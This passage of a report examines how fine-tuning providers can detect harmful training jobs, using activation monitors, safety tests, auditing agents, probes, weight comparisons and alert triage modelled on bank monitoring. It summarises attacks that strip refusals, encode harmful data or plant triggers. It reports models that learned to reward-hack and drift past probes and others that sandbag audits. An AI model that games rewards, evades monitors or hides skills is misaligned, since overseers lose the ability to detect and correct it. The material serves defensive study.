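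Some of the methods in the survey need more access than Tinker gives. The Cluster Separation Index, for example, needs access to a reward model's internal activity, where it looks for answers that fall far outside the usual pattern. Evaluator Stress Tests are closer to Bait because they make controlled changes to the model's answers during training.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, identifies a pattern of internal activity in GPT-4o that separated every misaligned model they examined from every well-behaved one. The researchers named it the "toxic persona" because it was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters. In some supervised fine-tuning experiments, this activity increased when only 5% of the training examples were bad, even though tests of the model's behavior still found nothing wrong. The researchers propose using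 such signals as an early warning system.

The same study found a simpler warning sign in reinforcement learning. When graders rewarded incorrect advice, the trained versions of o3-mini more often mentioned in their written reasoning that they were taking on another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. A provider that keeps the reasoning could easily search it for such remarks, although a customer might train a model that makes none.

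In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitored a model's activations during training for signs of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They first found the direction in the model's activations that corresponds to each of seven traits, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activations had moved along each direction. A small statistical model then used these seven measurements to predict how misaligned the language model had become.

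On 468 saved versions of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the check missed 1.8% of the dangerous versions and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. All of these false alarms came from training runs that later became dangerous. The best method using training loss alone missed 47% and wrongly flagged 15.9%, so the figures a provider already records during training are a poor substitute for the check.

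The check gave little advance warning. Of 24 dangerous runs, it flagged 16 at the same checkpoint as the behavior test, 4 earlier and 4 later. Its main advantage is that it is fast enough to run often, so the provider can save slower tests for the models the check flags.

This type of check also has to be recalibrated for each new model. When Nghiem and colleagues applied it to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibrating it, it missed every dangerous version. After recalibration, it missed 16.4%. A provider with 30 models would have to train deliberately misaligned versions of each one, and of any model it added later. The experiments also used only supervised fine-tuning, and Nghiem and colleagues leave open whether the same signals appear in reinforcement learning.

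A host like Thinking Machines may have thousands of adapters attached to one base model, and it can't calibrate a monitor for each. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, tested a monitor in roughly this situation. They trained it on only two adapters per model, one trained on ordinary examples and one trained entirely on examples of exploiting a flawed reward. They then tested it on adapters trained on mixtures of the two kinds of examples. Its F1 score, which combines the share of bad answers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 out of 1. They too had trained the adapters with SFT.

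Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used reinforcement learning in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, though their experiments had no malicious customer. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that let the model earn full marks without solving them. The two kinds of monitor for this cheating were a probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and a much larger language model that read Qwen3-4B's answers. The model lost reward whenever a monitor flagged cheating.

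Most of the runs ended in cheating anyway. The model first drifted towards forms of cheating that the probe already tended to miss. Later its internal activity shifted too, so the probe gave lower scores to the same kinds of answer. A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work. In simulations, monitors that were right only 70% or 90% of the time did at least as well as the real ones, because their mistakes were random and the model had no pattern to exploit. With the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt.

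Stronger penalties suppressed more cheating but were more likely to teach the model to evade the monitor. A probe trained on examples from the same task kept cheating low, but when the training data was reordered, the model's internal activity still shifted in a way that evaded the probe.

A provider could avoid much of this problem by using a monitor only to raise alerts, not to compute rewards. Training would then put no direct pressure on the model to evade the monitor. A customer who worked out what the monitor measures could still apply that pressure deliberately, so the provider would also have to withhold alerts from the customer while the job was running. Withholding them is harder to justify when the customer is honest, because a timely warning could let the customer fix a faulty grader.

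## Auditing the trained model and its use

When training ends, the provider can question the finished model and compare it with the original, instead of guessing from prompts or rewards what the job will do to it. This is possible even on Tinker, where Thinking Machines may never see the grader but holds the saved copies of the model. The provider still has to choose the right questions, because a model can pass every question in a standard test and misbehave on others.

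### Tests before release

Before a customer can deploy a tuned model, Microsoft simulates a conversation with it to see how often it gives harmful answers. Microsoft looks for the same four kinds of content as in its scan of the training data. If the model exceeds the acceptable rate in any category, the customer can't deploy it, gets a message naming the category, and pays nothing for the training. Microsoft stores only whether the model is deployable. This protects customers' privacy, but an investigator couldn't tell from the record whether a model had barely exceeded the limit or had answered every harmful request.

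OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes a similar test with 13 categories, including advice on how to commit illicit acts. Each category has its own threshold, and OpenAI blocks the model if too many answers fail in any category. Neither company publishes its thresholds. OpenAI also tells customers which categories their model failed, so that they can add training data and try again. A careless customer needs this information to fix the model, but a malicious customer could also learn from it.

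OpenAI and Microsoft also test unfinished models. When a customer pauses a job to try out the model so far, OpenAI puts that snapshot through its normal safety screening before the customer can use it. Microsoft does the same, according to *What's New in Azure AI Foundry Fine-tuning* (Muralidharan, 2025). Microsoft also pauses any RFT job automatically when its cost reaches $5,000, and the customer can then deploy the latest version. Screening these snapshots matters because Cao's attacks removed refusals within 50 training steps, so a half-finished model can be as harmful as a finished one.

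OpenAI keeps the three intermediate versions of each RFT model that have the highest average reward on the held-out prompts. If the grader rewards compliance with harmful requests, these versions would probably be the most harmful, so a provider has to test every version that a customer can use.

Neither company reports how often its test catches a harmful model. Such a test should easily catch a model like the gpt-oss-20b that Huang and colleagues trained on Tinker. Models that behave badly only under particular conditions, or that behave only slightly worse than before, are harder to catch.

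### Unstable scores and the pass mark

A pass mark works best if the same training job always gets about the same score. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that it often doesn't. They used SFT on harmless general-purpose questions to produce 150 saved versions of two small models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They then gave each version 440 unsafe requests and measured the share it fulfilled.

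In the most extreme case, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training, changed the score from 0.73 to 0.82, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. Scores also varied when Fraser and colleagues tested a single model five times, because a model normally picks its words partly at random. Allowing more randomness made the Llama models more harmful on average but had no clear effect on the Mistral ones.

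Some models near the pass mark will therefore pass or fail by luck. Suppose a provider asks each model 200 harmful questions and blocks any that answers more than 10. A model that answers 4% of such questions in the long run would fail about 18% of the time, and one that answers 7% would pass about 17% of the time. These figures cover only the luck of a single test, and differences between training runs would add to them.

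The provider could test borderline models again before deciding, and compare each with the original model under the same conditions. It should also count a customer's earlier failures, since a model that keeps narrowly failing will eventually pass by chance.

The safety test can also change. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reported that a model trained to plan data analysis had failed OpenAI's safety test. The customer then repeated an earlier job that had passed, using the same data, seed and settings, and it failed too. A reply announced that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. An honest customer can't diagnose such a failure, because nothing in the job has changed.

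Noise on this scale can't obscure the effect of the deliberate attacks, which moved harmful scores by 50 points or more. It matters most for accidental damage, where the real change may be only a few points. RFT might do less of that damage than the SFT in this study. The Llama model was much less harmful after Fraser and colleagues trained it on its own answers than after they trained it on human-written ones. RFT also trains a model on its own answers, although the grader determines which ones are reinforced.

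### Auditing agents

A fixed test uses the same questions for every model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) instead had an AI agent investigate each training job and decide what to ask. Schulman worked at Thinking Machines, but the study doesn't show whether the company uses such agents on Tinker.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, receives the training data, the original model and the tuned one. It can use up to six tools, in any order:

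- view single examples from the training data
- get a summary of the whole file, written by other models
- put the same question to both models
- run a standard set of 330 harmful requests
- run the same set in a form adapted to what it found in the data
- write and run short programs

When it has enough evidence, the agent gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10 with its reasons. The provider chooses the score at which it treats a job as harmful.

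In a typical successful audit, the agent noticed a pattern in the training data and wrote a harmful question that followed it. The original model refused or failed to understand the question, while the tuned model gave a harmful answer. Such adapted questions matter because several harmful models looked fairly safe on the standard set.

Egler and colleagues trained eight harmful models by SFT through OpenAI's service, and all eight got past the defences OpenAI had at the time. Two models dropped their refusals when given particular instructions. Another two attacks used encoded data, which disguises harmful material so that filters and human readers take it for something harmless. One attack hid a little harmful data in a large ordinary file. Two used insecure code to make the model behave badly in general, in one case only after a trigger. The last trained the model on harmless-looking output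 from an already misaligned model.

The five benign models were trained on general instructions, helpful answers, facts about proteins and disease, the Kashmiri language, and insecure code presented as teaching material. Egler and colleagues audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, for more than 1,400 audits in all. The table gives the detection rate at three false positive rates. The last column, AUROC, is the chance that a random audit of a harmful model scores higher than a random audit of a benign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

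| Tools | Detected at 0% false positives | At 1% | At 5% | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% | 0.563 |
| Standard test | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% | 0.761 |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% | 0.849 |
| Data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% | 0.788 |
| Data, questions and standard test | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% | 0.849 |
| Data, questions and adapted test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% | 0.865 |
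| Data, questions and summary | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% | 0.833 |
| Data, questions, adapted test and summary | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% | 0.811 |
| The same, plus programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 0.811 |

The best detection rate, 56.2%, is fragile because it depends on allowing a single false alarm. Each set of tools had 100 audits of benign models, so a 1% false positive rate means one false alarm. Allowing none cuts the detection rate to 6.2%. At the 1% rate, removing the programming tool cuts detection from 56.2% to 4.2%, but with five false alarms allowed, the two sets of tools perform almost identically. The difference at 1% probably comes from how a few benign audits happened to score. The 100 audits also covered only five models, far too few to establish how often ordinary customers would set off an alarm, or what a 1% rate would mean for a service with thousands of jobs.

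An agent with the data, the questions and the adapted test seems a safer choice. It caught 45.3% with no false alarms and had the highest AUROC.

The agents detected every type of attack at least some of the time. They gave some of their highest scores to the model with a trigger, perhaps because Sonnet 4's own training data included descriptions of such models. They did worst on the model trained on another model's output, whose training data contained no sign of the attack. Encoded data was also difficult, more so when the encoding took longer to work out. The agents tended to miss the small amount of harmful data in the large file when they looked at examples one at a time, but the summary tool helped them find it.

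Some of the high scores for benign models had identifiable reasons. The Kashmiri model occasionally answered harmful requests, though not very coherently or helpfully. The agent also gave the protein model high scores because it judged that the model gave false medical information. Giving the agent more tools made such findings more likely, and Egler and colleagues concede that a strong enough auditor could get a harmful answer out of any benign model. A provider would therefore need to check whether fine-tuning had made the model less safe, not just whether the agent could get a harmful answer from it.

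In one variation of the audit, a further agent read ten earlier audits of the same job, made its own enquiries and gave the final score. When the agents used only the data and questions, this raised the detection rate with no false alarms from 5.6% to 49.4%. A single audit with these tools took several minutes and cost about $1, while the training jobs cost $120 on average. Eleven audits would cost at least $11, more than half the price of the $20 attack on Tinker, so a provider might save them for jobs that look doubtful after a first audit.

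Egler and colleagues tried to distract their own auditor and failed, but they expect a sophisticated customer might succeed, for instance by writing training data that manipulates the auditor. A stronger auditor than Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, would probably identify more of the attacks, but it might also find more faults in benign models.

### Auditing a model trained by RFT

All eight attacks used SFT, so the training file contained the answers the model had learned to imitate. That file was the agent's most informative single source, with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.563 for questioning the models. In RFT the file may contain only prompts, so an agent that read only the file would lose much of this evidence.

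The provider could give the agent other evidence instead. On OpenAI's service, the agent could read the grader and the stored record of prompts, answers and scores. It could compare high-scoring answers with low-scoring ones to see what the training had reinforced. It could also write its own test answers, such as a polite refusal and a harmful reply, and run the grader on both. For a job that removes refusals, this evidence might be even clearer than an SFT file.

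On Tinker, the agent would have the model's answers and the numbers that the customer's script sent back for each one. If these numbers are advantages, their signs show which answers the customer encouraged, but the agent would have to infer why. Nobody appears to have measured how well an agent does with either kind of record.

The agent should also compare the tuned model with the provider's original. OpenAI lets customers start a new job from a model they have already tuned, so the version just before the latest job may have lost its safeguards in an earlier one. If the agent used that version as its baseline, it could find no change and pass a harmful model.

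### Activation probes

An auditing agent judges a model by its output, whereas a probe uses the model's activations, so it may detect a harmful request even if the text looks like nonsense. Youstra and colleagues (2025) tested probes on encoded data in *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*. They built a benchmark called CIFR from versions of Llama 3.1 70B they had tuned by SFT, some for ordinary purposes and some to answer harmful requests in an encoding.

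The probe works on one request at a time. It takes the activations at the last token of the request in layer 32 of the model, written $h(x)$ for a request $x$, and turns them into a single number between 0 and 1. A linear probe of this kind typically has the form

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h(x)+b)}}$$

where the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ come from training on examples labelled harmful or harmless. The provider then picks a threshold. It could reject a request that scores above 0.9, for example, and send one between 0.5 and 0.9 for review.

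Youstra and colleagues trained one probe on activations from several tuned models, including models that used four different encodings. They then tested it on new requests and on three encodings that were not in its training data. The table compares its accuracy with that of three alternatives.

| Test | Probe | A separate Claude model | The tuned model checking itself | OpenAI's moderation model |
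|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four encodings used to train the probe | 100% | 45.8–100% | 87.4–99.9% | 0% |
| Three new encodings | 96.8–99.5% | 80.7–100% | 88.5–99.7% | 0–0.2% |
| Models tuned on new ordinary data | 99.6–100% | 97.6–99.7% | 99.1–99.7% | 65.9–99.8% |

The probe scored more than 99% on every test except one new encoding, where it scored 96.8%. The moderation model was useless against encoded requests because it processes only the literal text. The Claude model, which was told to watch for encoded messages, did well on most of them but missed more than half of the harmful requests in its worst case. Using a tuned model to check itself is the riskiest choice because the customer's training may have changed how it judges.

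The probe needed some encoded requests in its training data to work well. A probe trained only on plain text did poorly on new encodings, and adding a single family of encodings improved it greatly. This suggests that the model represents harmful meaning in a similar way however the request is written. But two of the three new encodings closely resembled ones in the training set, so only one result, 99.5%, shows the probe working on an unfamiliar family.

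Harm also didn't correspond to a single direction in the activations. After Youstra and colleagues removed the direction their first probe used, they could train another probe that worked just as well, and they could repeat this for about 100 directions. One probe could miss harm that shows up in other directions, so a provider might run several. The researchers didn't test the probes against an adaptive attacker or on models trained by reinforcement learning.

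A probe is also narrower in scope than an auditing agent. It detects whether a particular request is harmful, but even a safe model can receive harmful requests. The provider would have to combine many of the probe's results, or compare them with the model's answers, before it could conclude anything about the training job.

### Comparing the weights

A provider that still has the original model can also compare it with the trained model to see what changed internally. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites evidence that training on a narrow subject shifts a model's activations even on unrelated text, and that the shift can reveal the subject. This could help a provider check whether a model learned what its customer said it would. *Diff Mining* (2026) mentions an objection to such results, that models tuned on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to detect.

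Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, need only the weights. Their method, TRACE, starts with a set of reference models, some trained to comply with harmful requests and others trained to refuse them or to do ordinary work. Let $\mu_C$ be the average change in the weights of the harmful group and $\mu_N$ the average for the others. TRACE finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to the change $\Delta W$ in the customer's model,

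$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

where neither coefficient can be negative. If the best mixture has $\gamma_C = 0.3$ and $\gamma_N = 0.1$, the score $s_H$ is 0.75, and the change looks mostly like harmful training.

The score rose steadily with the share of harmful examples in the training data across 760 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. TRACE's AUROC was between 0.91 and 1.00 in four kinds of test. In one of them, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same harmful prompts, one with answers that complied and the other with answers that refused. TRACE separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.988. That result is encouraging for customers who build content filters, because a check that reacted to harmful prompts alone would constantly flag them.

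A provider would need reference models for each base model it offers. Four to eight of each of the three types were enough in these tests, so a provider with 30 base models would have to train at least 360. Each training run is short. The evidence again covers only SFT, and harmful reinforcement learning changes a model's output much less than SFT does, so it may also change the weights differently or less.

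*CANARY* (2026) proposes an alternative check that compares the two models' activations on unlabelled prompts. Its AUROC falls to about 0.83 on models trained with a small LoRA adapter, which would matter for Tinker because it trains with LoRA. Bao and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.73 on their own models.

### Testing for new dangerous skills

The release tests at Microsoft and OpenAI check for harmful content. A model could pass them by refusing every openly harmful request, even if tuning had made it much better at breaking into computers. To detect this, a provider has to measure that skill by giving the original and tuned models the same tasks and comparing their results.

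A simple comparison can mislead because the original model may score badly only by refusing. Let $r_0$ and $r_1$ be the share of tasks that the model refuses before and after training, and $a_0$ and $a_1$ its accuracy on the tasks it attempts. If the refused tasks are about as hard as the others, the change in the score is

$$(1-r_1)a_1-(1-r_0)a_0=\underbrace{(r_0-r_1)\,a_0}_{\text{fewer refusals}}+\underbrace{(1-r_1)(a_1-a_0)}_{\text{more skill}}$$

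Suppose the original model refuses 75% of the tasks and gets 60% of the rest right, for a score of 15%. After training, it refuses none and gets 65% right. Of the 50-point rise, 45 points come from the lost refusals and 5 from new skill. The refusal rates are invented, but the two scores match Qwen2.5-7B's on WMDP-evil before and after harmful training.

The provider can separate the two effects by comparing the customer's model with a copy of the original that no longer refuses anything. OpenAI's researchers did this with o3. One copy would work for every customer who tunes the same base model, but the provider would have to guard it as carefully as the harmful model that Bait requires.

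RFT also gives the provider a measure that takes less work. OpenAI records the average reward on held-out prompts throughout a job. If the grader checks whether an attempted break-in works, and this average rises from 0.1 to 0.6, the model has gained the skill by the customer's own test. This works only where the provider can read the grader, so it can't be used with Tinker.

A provider also has to choose which skills to test. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) compared tuned models with their originals on a list of possible tasks, to find models secretly trained to give biased answers. When the affected task was missing from the list, the method failed to identify most of these models. A provider that tested only biology and cyberattack skills would likewise learn little about a model trained for fraud.

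A model can also hide a skill by deliberately doing badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Diff Mining* recounts a 2025 exercise in which auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging, and classified only one of the five correctly. Those models were built to deceive, and most customers would have no reason to build one like that. Still, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill than a high score is that it has one.

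Even a large, genuine gain doesn't prove misuse, since a company checking its own software would want the same gain. The provider can use the result to decide how closely to monitor the model afterwards and whether to let the customer download it.

### Monitoring the deployed model

Once a customer starts using a model, the provider can see what the customer wants from it. Suppose two security firms submit identical training jobs, but only one then asks its model to attack a hospital's network.

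OpenAI describes an automatic system for GPT-5 and later models that sorts requests by risk. An organisation that repeatedly makes high-risk requests gets error messages and a warning by email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to GPT-5. Enforcement currently focuses on suspicious biology and chemistry. OpenAI never listed GPT-5 for RFT on its own service, so this description doesn't show how closely it monitors tuned versions of older models.

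A week is a reasonable time for an honest company to find out which of its users is causing trouble. To help, OpenAI invites companies to send a safety identifier with each request, a code that stands for one end user without revealing a name. OpenAI can then delay that person's answers while it runs extra checks, or block the person without affecting the company's other users. It currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so a mistaken block could be permanent.

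Identifiers are optional, and the customer assigns them. They work well if an honest customer has a few malicious users, provided the customer stops blocked people from opening new accounts. They do little if the customer itself has harmful aims, because it could give each request a new identifier or none. In that case, the provider has to act against the whole organisation.

To withdraw a harmful model, a provider would also have to trace every copy of it and every later model that the customer trained from it. Muralidharan notes that on Microsoft's service, a customer's copy of a tuned model keeps working after the original is deleted.

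These controls end once a customer downloads the weights, because requests no longer pass through the provider's classifiers and the provider can't switch the model off. Tuned models at OpenAI expire with their base model, but a downloaded model does not. A site that hosts the weights could still run a check like TRACE, which needs neither the training data nor the customer's cooperation, but only if the customer publishes them.

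Thinking Machines could therefore hold each download until an audit is complete. The simplest audits Egler and colleagues ran took a few minutes and cost about $1 each. If audits on Tinker were similar, the wait would barely inconvenience an honest customer.

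## Turning alerts into decisions

A provider that holds every finished model until an audit is complete still has to decide what to do with the models the audit flags. Most flagged models will probably be legitimate, because harmful jobs are likely to be rare and even a good audit wrongly flags some of the many legitimate ones.

### Why most alerts are likely to be false

At a false positive rate of 1%, the best detection rate that Egler and colleagues measured for their auditing agents was 56.2%. If a service ran 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 were harmful, audits with these rates would catch about 5.6 of the harmful jobs and wrongly flag about 100 of the 9,990 legitimate ones. Only about 5% of the alerts would be correct.

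In general, if $\pi$ is the share of jobs that are harmful, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false positive rate, then

$$\text{share of alerts that are right}=\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)f}$$

The result depends heavily on $\pi$, which no provider appears to have published. The first column of the table is therefore an assumption.

| Harmful jobs in 10,000 (assumed) | Harmful jobs caught | Harmful jobs missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right |
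|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 100 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 5.6 | 4.4 | 100 | 5% |
| 100 | 56 | 44 | 99 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 562 | 438 | 90 | 86% |

A better detection rate would not help much. With 10 harmful jobs, even if an audit caught all of them at the same false positive rate, only 9% of its alerts would be correct. For half of the alerts to be correct at the present detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%. To show that an audit had reached that rate, a provider would need to run it on about 5,300 legitimate jobs without a false alarm.

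The 1% rate is uncertain because it comes from repeated audits of only five legitimate models. Even if none of the five had raised an alarm, the evidence would have been weak. If 45% of all legitimate customers had models that set off the check, there would still be a 5% chance of picking five that didn't. Ordinary customers might also cause fewer false alarms than these five models did, since Egler and colleagues deliberately included difficult cases. The figure of 100 false alarms is therefore only an illustration.

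Once a check is running, a provider can estimate its false positive rate by counting alerts. If one job in a thousand is harmful, nearly all alerts are false, so the share of jobs that raise an alert (1.06% in this example) is close to the false positive rate. Missed jobs are much harder to count. About four harmful jobs would remain among the roughly 9,900 that raised no alert, and a reviewer who examined 100 of those at random would have only a 4% chance of finding one. The provider would learn more by submitting its own harmful jobs and seeing how many the check catches.

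### Adding a second check

A second check on the flagged jobs can remove many of the false alarms. If it catches 80% of harmful jobs and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones, and its errors are independent of the first check's, about 4.5 harmful jobs and 5 false alarms remain. Almost half of the alerts are then correct, but the two checks together catch 45% of harmful jobs, down from 56% with the first check alone.

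The provider could instead run both checks on every job and act if either raises an alert. That would catch about 9 of the 10 harmful jobs but produce nearly 600 false alarms.

Both calculations assume that the second check is no more likely to flag a legitimate job if the first check flagged it. This is often untrue, because the same feature of a job can trigger both. For example, a fixed safety test might detect the same harmful answers from the Kashmiri model that the auditing agent found. If half of the false alarms survived the second check instead of 5%, about 50 would remain, and only 8% of the remaining alerts would be correct.

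Using a different AI model as the second auditor may not solve this. Egler and colleagues found that o3, with access to the training data and the models before and after fine-tuning, caught 16.6% of harmful jobs at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. These rates don't show whether the two auditors made mistakes on the same jobs. Auditors could easily do so if they read the same file and ask the same model similar questions.

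Dependence between the two checks is less of a problem for catching harmful jobs if the provider acts only on jobs that both checks flag. The harmful jobs that the first check catches are probably the more obvious ones, so the second may catch more than 80% of them. If the provider acts on either alert, dependence means fewer harmful jobs are caught, because those that the first check misses are probably hard for the second to catch too.

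A second check is therefore most useful if it draws on evidence the first one didn't have. After an audit of the model, that could be the grader, the customer's history or proof that the customer has permission to test the software in question. Even then, both checks will sometimes be wrong about the same case. If a safety researcher had permission to remove refusals, for example, both the grader and the model would look suspicious, and only the record of that permission would explain them.

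### How banks work through their alerts

Banks have the same problem on a much larger scale. Their transaction monitoring software compares payments with patterns thought to indicate crime, and some systems also look for changes in a customer's usual behaviour. Investigators then decide whether to dismiss each alert, refer it to the team that checks customers, or file a report.

FinCEN divides this work into six stages in FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020):

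1. Run a monitoring system, which may be manual or automated.
2. Review each alert to see whether it is a false positive.
3. Gather more information on the remaining alerts and turn them into cases.
4. Decide whether each case is suspicious enough to report.
5. Record the reasons for any decision not to report.
6. Write and file the report for the others.

Most alerts get no further than the second stage. In 2018, one community bank reviewed about 7,000 alerts, investigated 60 and reported nine, or about 0.1% of the alerts, according to *Bank Secrecy Act* (2020) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. GAO studied only 11 banks and cautions that they don't represent the rest.

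*The Future of Transaction Monitoring* (Redhead, 2021) estimates that, across the banking industry, about 70 to 95% of alerts are false and 2 to 10% lead to a report. Redhead, who used to work on financial crime at HSBC, interviewed 63 specialists and found such data hard to collect. Banks call the first figure a false positive rate, but it is the share of alerts that are false, whereas the 1% in the auditing study is the share of legitimate jobs that are flagged. By the banks' definition, the auditing agents in the example would have a false positive rate of about 95%, at the top of Redhead's range. None of these figures shows how many alerts concerned real crimes, since a bank can dismiss an alert about a guilty customer or report an innocent one.

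Once an alert has become a case, it is much more likely to be reported. FinCEN uses an estimate from an industry survey of 13 banks that banks report 42% of their cases. GAO's community bank reported 15% of its investigations. Reviewers can narrow down alerts this way because at each stage they add information that the software didn't have.

Monitoring and investigation accounted for about 83% of suspicious activity reporting costs at the banks in GAO's study, while completing and filing reports accounted for only 7%. FinCEN allows 20 minutes to decide on a case and 25 minutes to record why it doesn't merit a report.

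At those rates, a fine-tuning provider would need about 77 hours to review the 105 or so alerts in the example and write up the false ones. At $50 an hour, the work would cost less than 40 cents for each of the 10,000 jobs, so even a service that sells $20 jobs could afford it. The estimate is probably low, because FinCEN's 20 minutes don't include gathering the evidence. One small bank told GAO that it spent about 80 hours on each of two reports of possible fraud involving older customers. But most alerts should take much less time, and a check can still be useful when 95% of its alerts are false, if an alert only starts a review.

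Redhead suspects that banks get so many false alerts because they search for criminal patterns within their own data, which is harder than noticing that a known customer's behaviour has changed. A fine-tuning provider could make more use of such changes. If a company that has trained ten models on insurance claims suddenly submits a job about breaking into networks, the provider can ask the company why. This doesn't help with a new customer's first job, and one job may be all a customer with harmful aims needs.

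### Harm spread over several jobs

US banks must generally report every cash transaction above $10,000. Some customers split a large sum into smaller deposits to stay below that threshold, which is itself a crime, called structuring. A bank must add together cash transactions made on the same business day if it knows they are by or for the same person. Three deposits of $9,000 on one day would then count as $27,000. The rule does not cover the same deposits spread over three days, but the bank must still file a suspicious activity report if it suspects the customer is trying to avoid the threshold.

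A customer could spread harmful training over several jobs or accounts so that no single job looks serious. Banks add up related transactions, and the provider can likewise assess related jobs together. It can compare each model with its own original model instead of the previous version, and review accounts jointly if they share an owner or payment method.

Structuring, which means splitting cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 reporting limit, is often easy to recognise. At one bank in GAO's study, most suspicious activity reports concerned structuring, and each took less than two hours to investigate and file. Fine-tuning has no such public threshold, so a provider can't look for customers who stay just below one. Splitting training into several runs isn't suspicious in itself either, because developers routinely train a model, test it, change something and train it again.

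Adding up alerts by customer also creates a source of error. Suppose that 500 honest customers run 20 jobs each, and that 1% of the 10,000 jobs raise a false alarm. If the alarms fall at random, each customer has an 18% chance of at least one, and about 91 customers will be wrongly suspected of misuse. If the alarms are instead triggered by certain kinds of work, all 100 could fall on the same five customers, who would be flagged on every job.

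A provider that treats repeated alerts as strong evidence would clear nearly all of the 91 customers but might ban the five. It should therefore find out what caused the first alert before counting the next one against the customer. FinCEN expects writing the record of a dismissed case to take longer than the decision, but the record lets the next reviewer see whether a new alert has the same innocent explanation.

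Banks and providers can each add up only the activity they see, so a person who splits the work between two companies looks like a small customer to each. Redhead doubts that reforms within individual banks can overcome this.

### Matching the response to the evidence

How sure a provider needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let $p$ be the probability that a job is harmful, $B$ the damage that a response would prevent if it is, and $C$ the cost to the customer if it isn't. The response does more good than harm on average if $pB$ is greater than $(1-p)C$, or

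$$p>\frac{C}{B+C}$$

Suppose a day's delay costs an honest customer $100, and releasing a harmful model would do $10,000 of damage. Holding the model is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above about 1%, so an alert that is right 5% of the time is enough. Closing the account might cost an honest company $10,000. If the provider is already holding the model, closing the account prevents only the damage from later attempts. If that damage would also be $10,000, closing the account is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is above 50%. Two independent checks that agree, as in the earlier example, fall just short of that threshold.

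These amounts are invented, and nobody can reliably price the damage a model might do. The order of the responses depends less on the exact figures.

| Response | Cost to an honest customer | Evidence it should need |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the model | A short delay | One alert |
| Have a person review the job | More delay and some loss of privacy | One alert |
| Ask the customer | Time spent on answers and documents | An alert that the reviewer can't explain from the job's records |
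| Refuse to release the model | The training, and any product that depends on it | A repeatable loss of safeguards or gain in dangerous skill, with no approved purpose |
| Close the account | Every project on the service | Evidence about the customer, such as a false identity, harmful use of an earlier model, or new attempts after a clear warning |

Withholding a model and closing an account require different kinds of evidence. A model that has lost its refusals is dangerous whatever the customer intended, so tests of the model can be enough to justify withholding it. Those tests can't show that the customer meant any harm, since the customer may have removed the refusals by accident, as Huang and colleagues describe. A ban should therefore rest on something the customer did or said.

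If the customer can download the weights, the provider has to hold them before it investigates the alert, because it can't take them back once they are released. A mistaken hold delays the customer by a day. The provider should also set itself a deadline for reviewing the hold, since otherwise it could end up refusing the customer without ever having decided to.

OpenAI uses a similar scale for users of its deployed models. It calls a delayed answer a "lower-consequence intervention" and reserves irreversible blocks for "high confidence" violations. An irreversible block should require more evidence than one that an appeal could lift.

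Bait, the defence that reverses the rewards when a grader appears harmful, lets a provider respond during training. It is milder than a refusal in one respect, since the job continues and the provider accuses nobody. But an honest customer could pay for a model that failed to improve and never learn why. A provider using Bait should at least tell customers afterwards how often it changed their rewards, because they can't appeal against a decision they don't know about.

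### Explanations and appeals

Complaints on OpenAI's forum give some idea of what a wrongly blocked customer might experience, though outsiders can't check whether the customers' files were harmless.

In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a customer wrote that OpenAI had rejected a file as unsafe for several GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models, although the same file had worked with GPT-3.5. The customer asked OpenAI's staff to look at the rejected jobs or explain possible causes. Another customer complained that they had spent time and money on a dataset and OpenAI had blocked it a month later.

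The customer in *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, whose earlier dataset had passed and then failed, at least got advice to wait a day or two before retrying a rejected job. That advice suggests a fault in OpenAI's system, but the customer had to discover it alone.

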